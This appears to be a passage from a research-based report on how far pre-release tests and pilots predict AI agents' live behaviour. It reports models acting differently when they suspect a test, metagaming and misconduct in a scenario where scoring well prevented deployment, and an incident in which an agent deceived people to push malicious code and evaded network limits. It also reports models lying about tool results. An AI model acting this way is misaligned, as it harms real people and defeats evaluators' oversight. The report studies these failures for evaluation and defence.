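Another way is to count how often a model mentions a test unprompted. The two measures can give very different results. In AISI's challenges, Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted some of that suspicion, but a model's not mentioning a test is not good evidence that it hasn't noticed one. In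 *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal that distinguished tests from ordinary prompts in all six open models they studied. However, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show it.

The third measure is broader. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI count reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lies outside the task's scenario. They call this metagaming, and a model can do it without thinking it is in a test. If the benefits agent leaves a neighbour's file closed because an auditor might read the log, it is metagaming. It might open the file in live operation if it concluded that nobody kept a log.

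During part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model, metagaming increased in both alignment tests and ability tests, before any safety training. Explicit recognition of an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of samples in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the ability tests. OpenAI also found metagaming in a small fraction of live conversations.

Metagaming can accompany good or bad conduct. In one scenario, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. Between late in that stage of training and release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of samples, and misconduct from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In another scenario, which tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the later training had taught the model to behave well for the right reasons or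 merely to stop mentioning oversight.

A little algebra shows why none of these measures is enough. Suppose that the benefits agent suspects a test in a share *r* of pilot claims and a share *q* of live ones. It fails at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it does not. If nothing else differs between the pilot and live use, then:

pilot failure rate − live failure rate = (*r* − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

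The three measures help with *r* and *q*, but they do not estimate *a* − *b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, recognition does not bias the pilot's result, however common it is. But suppose the agent never fails when it suspects a test and fails once in 100 claims when it does not. If it suspects a test in 45 per cent of pilot claims and 1 per cent of live ones, the pilot predicts 110 failures in a month of 20,000 claims, and the department has 198 in live use.

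The department cannot find *a* − *b* by comparing the claims where the agent mentioned a test with the rest, because the claims that make the agent suspect a test may also be the more tempting ones. Finding it requires changing whether the agent believes it is being tested while keeping the claim the same.

### Experiments that change the model's belief

The simplest way to check is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this with a task in which a note about a donation could bias a model's answers. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, the models mentioned testing more often and showed much less bias. This also suggests that the models hadn't already silently assumed they were being tested, since the added sentence would then have made no difference.

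Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with various introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the models were told a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when they were told the situation was real. If belief in a test were all that mattered, these two introductions should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any reminder that the answer has consequences makes a model more careful.

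Calling a situation hypothetical sometimes had the reverse effect. It raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points in one small model, Qwen2 7B, though most models showed no significant change. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5 per cent of the time when the task was real and 10.7 per cent when it was hypothetical. Ambiguous answers accounted for most of the difference, and clear compliance hardly changed.

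A model's behaviour can also depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. To check whether these thoughts caused the behaviour, the researchers inserted them into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction.

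*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) located internal activity associated with test awareness, then strengthened or weakened it while the models worked. On realistic harmful tasks, weakening it raised Qwen3's compliance from 20.1 to 41.8 per cent, while strengthening it raised QwQ's from 36.2 to 56.3 per cent. An ordinary test might therefore make Qwen3 look safer than it is and QwQ more dangerous. But this technique, called steering, can affect more than a model's belief that it is being tested. When Heidari and colleagues steered one model too strongly, it returned empty answers.

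Anthropic has used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that suppressing features related to suspicion cut the model's mentions of testing from 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. If those figures are right, the original score of 0 depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

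A model can still behave differently in tests after all detectable mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7.0 points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller one. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* reports more success in removing such a difference from a similar model, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity instead of its words. Both studies used models deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, and a habit that a model acquired by itself might be harder to find.

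The benefits department could run a small version of these experiments by giving the agent the same claims twice, once with placeholder names and a note about a trial and once with realistic names and no note, and clearing its memory in between. If the agent's behaviour differed more between the two versions than between identical runs, its belief about whether it was being tested probably affected what it did. Finding no such difference would be ambiguous, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

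### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cyber-security challenge on a simulated network, with a connection to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

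Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. AISI (2026) published the results of its inquiry in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and the longer study by Järviniemi and colleagues. The researchers replayed the episode with simulated tools and no internet access, starting just before the attack, when Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its progress. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and ran 25 replays at each level of evidence.

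The evidence made no difference to the attack rate, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay with all 16 edits in place. But once about four edits were in place, the model said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope when the researchers stopped the task and asked. Only adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced the attacks, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

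This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that a model behaves badly only because it thinks the people involved aren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that allow it to finish its task. The model took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many real programmers use them. It sometimes also cited the year, 2026, though this was correct. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed towards a simulation. The researchers have only indirect evidence that training caused this bias, and because the replay was a simulation, some doubt remains about what the model believed.

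Newer Anthropic models attempted far fewer attacks, but they were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the change.

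The incident is also a warning about the tests themselves. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, so Mythos 5 did not break out of its sandbox. AISI also had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In October 2026, agents in another company's alignment test probed a research organisation's website and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

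A benefits department should therefore block outside connections before its pilot starts, and open one only if the test needs it and someone is monitoring it. It should not rely on telling the agent that everyone in the pilot is fictional, because that gives the agent a reason to ignore any harm if a letter reaches a real claimant.

### Which safety claims depend on recognition

An agent that suspects it is being inspected may be unusually careful during a pilot, which makes it look safer than it is. If it instead treats the pilot as a game, it may take risks that it would avoid with real claimants and look more dangerous than it is.

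The department should not discount a harmful action merely because the agent called the situation a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such actions as important evidence, partly because models also mistake live use for a simulation. The department should be more suspicious of a clean result. When newer models did well in AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research, the institute said it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised an evaluation.

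How much this matters depends on whether a safety claim rests on the agent's choices or on something that works whatever the agent chooses:

| Safety claim | Exposed to recognition | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the task | Poor results, if the agent has a reason to do badly on purpose | Correct decisions on new claims, which show that it has the ability |
| It keeps to its permissions | It leaves alone a file that it could open | The records system refuses to open the file |
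| It stops when told | It obeys an officer's message | The officer cuts off its access to the tools |
| It does not leak data | It leaves private details out of a letter | The mail system cannot send to an unapproved address |
| It fails rarely | The rate at which it makes harmful choices | The rate at which a fixed check stops a given harmful action |

The department can test a blocked permission without running the agent. A tester logs in with the agent's account, orders a payment above the limit and checks that the payment system rejects it. The result will hold in live operation if the live account has the same settings. But the test covers only the route the tester tried. During the AISI incident, an agent got round some network restrictions with an anonymity service, so the department also needs to look for other ways to make the same payment.

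## How much a number of clean runs proves

Although a single failure shows that failures are possible, a clean record can't rule them out. It only puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If the benefits agent decides all 300 masked claims without a failure, that limit is higher than the department might expect.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent fails on a share *f* of claims, and the claims are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each run is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and therefore:

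probability of *n* clean runs = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the highest rate that survives:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99 per cent, so the pilot has not ruled out 199 failures a month among 20,000 monthly claims.

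| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Monthly failures not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1,163 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 199 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The 95 per cent means that, whatever the agent's true failure rate, a pilot of this kind will produce a bound below that rate at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this agent fails on fewer than 1 per cent of claims. That chance would also depend on what the department believed about the agent before the pilot.

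Each tenfold reduction in the bound on the failure rate takes ten times as many clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the requirement at 299 clean runs for a rate of 1 per cent, 2,995 for 0.1 per cent and 29,956 for 0.01 per cent. The department would need about a month and a half's caseload without a failure to show that its agent fails on fewer than one claim in 10,000.

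A bad agent can easily pass a small pilot. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 claims has a 74 per cent chance of handling 300 without a failure. The largest of the eight published test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, and an agent with the same failure rate would still have a 12 per cent chance of completing it without an error. Whether a clean record counts as a pass also depends on the error rate the testers have set as their limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an evaluation method that produced no false positives on 20 components. The upper bound on its false positive rate was 13.9 per cent, and the result was "safety confirmed" because the limit, set in advance, was 20 per cent.

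If one of the 300 claims fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1.57 per cent, or 314 claims a month. The department would need 473 claims with only that one failure to bring the bound back below 1 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs in simulated environments, uses the same method with 90 per cent confidence. At that level, about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent, but the number of runs needed rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5 per cent.

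The department cannot simply keep adding claims until the bound looks good. As *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out, an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Sequential methods allow repeated checks, but the department has to choose one before it starts. If it repairs the agent after a failure, it has to restart the count on fresh claims.

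A clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose the department tests its agent on 300 claims to find out whether it fails on 1 per cent of claims or 0.5 per cent. At the higher rate it should expect three failures, so a clean record is 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate, and even a record with one failure is 2.3 times as likely. If the choice is between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a clean record hardly distinguishes the two rates, while one failure is 1.7 times as likely at the higher rate. By Kaur's formula, a clean record and a single failure in a test of this size are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about one in 430 and the lower rate is half that.

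For very rare harms, Kaur recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe agents and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against the benefits agent, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe agent fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, an ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far. But the department would have to find out how well the attack works, for example by trying it on an agent with a deliberate fault. And if the expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, they count as one trial.

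### Miles without a fatal crash

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Fortune (2016) reported 32,028 deaths on American roads in 2013, in roughly 3 trillion miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their answer as 275 million miles without a death, to demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

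A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

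In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor later asked why the calculation assumed only 100 cars. They pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but a fleet that large on public roads is closer to live use than to a test.

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis have now driven 271 million miles in live use without a driver. This is almost the RAND distance, but reaching that distance does not by itself demonstrate the RAND death rate. The calculation assumes that nobody dies in all those miles and that the system stays the same, but Waymo has kept changing its software.

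The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

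These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to this average.

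### Claims that the trial left out

An average over test cases may be equally misleading about a kind of claim that the pilot rarely or never included. Kaur shows that a clean test places no upper limit on the live failure rate unless something links the test cases to live ones. If an agent fails only in a situation that is very rare in the test but very common in live use, it can pass nearly every test case and still fail nearly every live one.

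Suppose that 2 per cent of live claims are of a kind absent from the pilot, perhaps because masking or synthesis removed them. If the department knows nothing about how the agent handles these claims, it has to allow for a failure on every one:

upper bound = 0.98 × 0.99% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%

That is 595 claims a month instead of 199. With 3,000 clean runs of the same kinds, the figure would still be 420, and no number of such runs can bring it below 400.

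If the department can do another 150 runs, it should therefore use them on the missing kind of claim. If all 150 are clean, the limit falls from 595 failures a month to about 249, compared with 530 if the runs use familiar claims. The figure of 249 uses a stricter 97.5 per cent bound for each group, so that both bounds hold together with 95 per cent confidence.

The department also needs evidence for the figure of 2 per cent. It could draw real claims at random and have officers check whether each belongs to a kind that the pilot included. The rule of three applies here too. If all of 300 real claims belong to those kinds, up to 1 per cent of the caseload may still be of kinds the pilot left out. But sorting claims takes much less work than testing the agent on them, so the department could sort several thousand.

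All these figures assume that the agent fails as often in live use as in the pilot on the kinds of claim the pilot covered. Slow tools, difficult claimants or an agent that recognizes the test could each make this false, and more clean runs would not reveal it. The only direct check is to compare a forecast with later live results, as OpenAI has done using replayed conversations.

Published tests are often quite unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Some difference is to be expected, because the benchmarks imitate attacks and the real requests were mostly innocent. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

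### Near-duplicates

Three hundred claims may contain much less than 300 claims' worth of evidence. Suppose the department writes 30 claims and asks a language model for ten versions of each. If the agent can cope with one version, it can probably cope with the other nine, so those nine add little. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each family contains *m* cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family, then:

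effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9 per cent, or 376 failures a month. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the correlation is 1, the claims count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. Kaur warns that using the effective number in the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation. A clean pilot gives no estimate of the correlation, because it has no failures that could show clustering. The department would have to estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or assume a cautious value.

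AI developers' published results can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) deliberately selected examples in which developers reported no or almost no dangerous behaviour, so it does not show how common such reporting is. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these figures can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the zero-failure formula. If a developer reports 0 per cent without a total, readers cannot tell whether the count was exactly zero.

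Kaur gives an older example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to problematic responses, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were problematic, which is closer to what users experience.

### When the agent has to succeed every time

Repeated runs of one claim show whether the agent gets that claim right every time, but reveal little about other claims. If the agent succeeds on 95 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds on eight in a row 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸). A claimant whose payment it reviews eight times a year would have about a one in three chance of at least one error that year.

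Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. If testers run a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, they estimate it by counting the possible groups of *k* runs:

pass^k = (number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) / (number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs)

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimated chance that two runs both succeed (*k* = 2) is 80 per cent. The overall estimate is the average across tasks.

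GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of single runs in τ-bench's shop, but it succeeded in all of eight runs only about 25 per cent of the time. Newer agents score higher, but these figures illustrate how reliability can vary between tasks. If GPT-4o had had a 61 per cent chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2 per cent of the time. The actual figure was much higher because it did some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly.

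An average success rate of 95 per cent could mean that every claimant occasionally gets a wrong decision, or that one claimant in twenty gets a wrong decision at every review. The benefits department should find out which is true of its agent. In the second case, asking the agent to reconsider will not help, and the department needs to find those claimants and send them to an officer.

Some harms also require several successes in a row. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to leak another claimant's file. The agent has to find the file, open it, copy the contents and send them to an outside address. Testers set up the system at the start of each step and try that step ten times, and the agent never completes any of them. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what such a record proves about a longer series of attempts, counting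 each attempt at a single step as one.

The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record shows with 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of finishing is at most 1 per cent over 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10. When the chance of success at each step is *p*, and *p* is small, the chance of finishing *k* steps within a large number of attempts, *B*, is approximately:

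- *B* *pᵏ* if every failure erases all progress
- (*Bp*)ᵏ / *k*! if the agent keeps its progress

The figure of 169 can be reconstructed from the success rate per step. The most dangerous agent that could plausibly have produced the record would complete each step about 8.8 per cent of the time, so it would complete all four in a row about 6 times in 100,000. A run of four could start at any of the first 166 of 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one such run is about 1 per cent.

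A benefits agent that starts each claim with an empty memory is safer in this respect than one that keeps notes, because the notes could preserve a half-finished leak. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to complete a step in live use than in the prepared tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption.

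### Severity

The zero-failure bound is the same however serious the failure. After 300 clean claims, it is 1 per cent for both misaddressed reminders and wrongly stopped disability payments. The department might tolerate misaddressed reminders at that rate, but if each stopped payment costs a claimant £400, the pilot has not ruled out losses of about £80,000 a month, not counting missed rent or illness. The department should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of failure before the pilot. It might accept one misaddressed reminder in 100 claims but only one wrongly stopped payment in 10,000. A run of 300 clean claims would then be enough to show only that the system meets the limit for reminders.

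Counting runs can also understate a failure that affects many people. If the agent overwrites a whole district's account numbers while deciding one claim, that still counts as one failed run.

Kaur connects the severity of a failure to the number of clean runs needed. Suppose a regulator considers launching an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the two kinds of system equally likely. It should then require evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 per cent from half that rate to that standard takes 915 clean runs. The same comparison takes 9,204 runs for a rate of 0.1 per cent and 92,097 for 0.01 per cent. The most evidence is therefore needed for the worst failures, and because these are usually also rare, a department can seldom get enough from clean runs.

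### Correcting an artificial sample with real claims

A department that knows its live caseload can correct a pilot that has the wrong mixture of claims. Suppose half of the 300 pilot claims are difficult ones, which make up only 5 per cent of live claims. The agent fails on 15 of the 150 difficult claims and 3 of the 150 ordinary ones, or 6 per cent overall. Reweighting gives each kind its live share:

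estimated failure rate = 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%

The forecast falls from 1,200 failures a month to 480. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) allows this reweighting only if every kind of live claim appears in the pilot and claims of the same kind fail equally often in the pilot and in live use. Reweighting cannot change the estimate from a pilot with no failures, since a weighted average of zeros is zero.

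Their main method, prediction-powered inference, combines a small number of reliable results with many cheap predictions. Suppose the department runs its agent on 5,300 masked claims drawn at random from the live caseload. A language model judges every decision, and officers carefully check 300 of them. Let *Yᵢ* be 1 if the officers find a failure in claim *i* and 0 if they do not, and let *f*(*Xᵢ*) be the language model's verdict on the same claim. With *n* claims that the officers check and *N* others, *X̃ᵢ*, that only the model judges:

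estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*Xᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*)

The first term is the model's failure rate on the large sample, and the rest subtracts its average error on the small one. If the model finds failures in 4 per cent of the 5,000 other claims, and in 15 of the 300 where the officers find 18, the estimate is 4% − (5% − 6%) = 5%. The margin of error is:

±1.96 √(*σ*²₍f−Y₎/*n* + *σ*²₍f₎/*N*)

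Here *σ*²₍f−Y₎ is the variance of the model's errors and *σ*²₍f₎ is the variance of its verdicts. If the model missed six of the officers' failures and raised three false alarms, the margin is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 from the officers' checks alone. Officers would have to check about 525 claims to get the same precision without the model. If the model judges poorly, the interval is wider, but the estimate is still unbiased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes an adjustable version that gives a poor model's verdicts less weight. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the officers' checks alone.

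Both groups of claims must come from the live population. *PERRY* (2025) likewise assumes a large set of actual observations, with the model supplying only the missing verdicts. Invented claims do not meet this condition, however good the judge is. Masked claims may, if the department samples them at random and the masking does not affect the result. But the officers in this example are checking what the agent did in a copy of the claims system, so the estimate applies to failures in the copy. To estimate live failures, they would have to check decisions from live operation.

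The formula for the margin also breaks down when failures are very rare. If neither the officers nor the model finds any, both variances and the margin are zero, which would wrongly imply that the agent never fails. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that the usual approximation gets worse in small samples and suggests resampling the data instead, but resampling a set of zeros produces only zeros. The department would have to use the zero-failure bound or a method with guarantees for small samples.

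Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used such a method on a robot arm that picks up objects. A simulator took the place of the language model, and real trials took the place of the officers. They tested the robot on 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and on hundreds more in simulation only. For one control program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and using the simulations cut the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25 per cent. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent. But when they tested that second program from a different set of starting positions, the correlation was close to zero and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

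Adding simulated trials soon stopped narrowing the interval. Even with 50,000 of them, the interval could not shrink below a width set by the differences between the 60 real trials and their simulated counterparts. The experiment only approximately met the condition about live inputs, because the extra simulated objects came from separate digital collections, which Badithela and colleagues filtered to resemble the real ones. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) reports a larger gain, with intervals about half as wide on average as those of earlier methods, but one version varied so much that its intervals could also be wider.

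### What synthetic test data can prove

Methods that use synthetic data all need some real data. The review *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data adds an error that grows with the mismatch between them. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* that only test data from the real distribution can reliably settle whether synthetic training data have helped. By the same reasoning, a pilot that uses only invented claims can't reliably settle how well the system will handle real ones.

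Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, studied the testing problem directly. They divide all possible cases into regions of similar cases, and measure how much a model's errors on synthetic cases differ from its errors on real cases in the same region. With unlimited data, their result is simple:

true error rate ≥ synthetic error rate − average real–synthetic difference

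This is a lower bound, so it could show that the benefits agent fails on at least 2 per cent of claims, which might be a good reason to stop a launch, but never that it fails on at most 2 per cent. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no computable upper bound. They also assume that the synthetic cases fall into the regions in the same proportions as live ones.

The researchers tested the method on tables of loan, marketing and census data, with a confidence level of about 80 per cent. For one model that predicts whether bank customers will accept an offer, the true error rate was 10.2 per cent. The estimate from synthetic data alone was 21.5 per cent, while the method gave a lower bound of 9.6 per cent. The main experiments favoured the method, because the generator learned from the same large real dataset used to calculate the true error. In one of the tests with generators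 trained on less data, the estimate from synthetic data alone was 46.5 per cent when the true figure was 10.5 per cent, but the lower bound was still reasonably close at 8.3 per cent. The researchers have not tested the method on text, which makes up much of a benefits claim.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) combines a few real cases with many synthetic ones to produce a set of possible answers for a new case, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the synthetic data are, but the method needs some real cases, and the guarantee does not limit how often an agent takes a harmful action.

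*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) comes closest to the situation of a department that has only invented claims. It uses earlier tasks to estimate the gap between synthetic and real results, then corrects for that gap in a new task that has only synthetic data. This requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning the new one could just as well have been any of the earlier ones. If the department had already piloted and launched dozens of similar agents, it could compare each pilot with its live results and use the differences to correct the next pilot. A department running its first pilot can't do this because it has no earlier results to compare.

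## Replaying masked conversations to forecast failure rates

An organisation can test whether masked data predict live behaviour by using them to forecast how often a system will fail, then putting the system into use and counting the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT. They took masked conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and measured how often the successor misbehaved. They then measured the same thing in the successor's live conversations. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation.

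### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates live operation.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
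4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader labels as a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, the same grader labels live conversations with the new model. The researchers check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast came.

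The benefits department could do the same before replacing its claims agent with a second version. It would take last month's masked claims, cut each off just before the old agent wrote to the claimant, and have the new agent write the letter.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour for each release except GPT-5, making 60 forecasts. Eleven categories cover harmful content or harmful handling of vulnerable users, such as unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. None of the 20 covers leaks of personal data or unauthorised payments.

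The study leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. It used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other organisations' software uses the models. It also excluded every conversation with a file attachment, because the researchers' software could not handle attachments. A benefits agent would probably run through the API and regularly read attached payslips, so the main results come from traffic quite unlike its own.

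A forecast can also match the live figure when both are wrong, because the same grader produces both. If the grader misses half the invented facts in the replayed conversations, it will probably miss about half in the live ones too.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the blog post that announced the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for an actual rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

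These figures make the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. Anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have ranked the categories roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

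The forecasts are more useful when something does change. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
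| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

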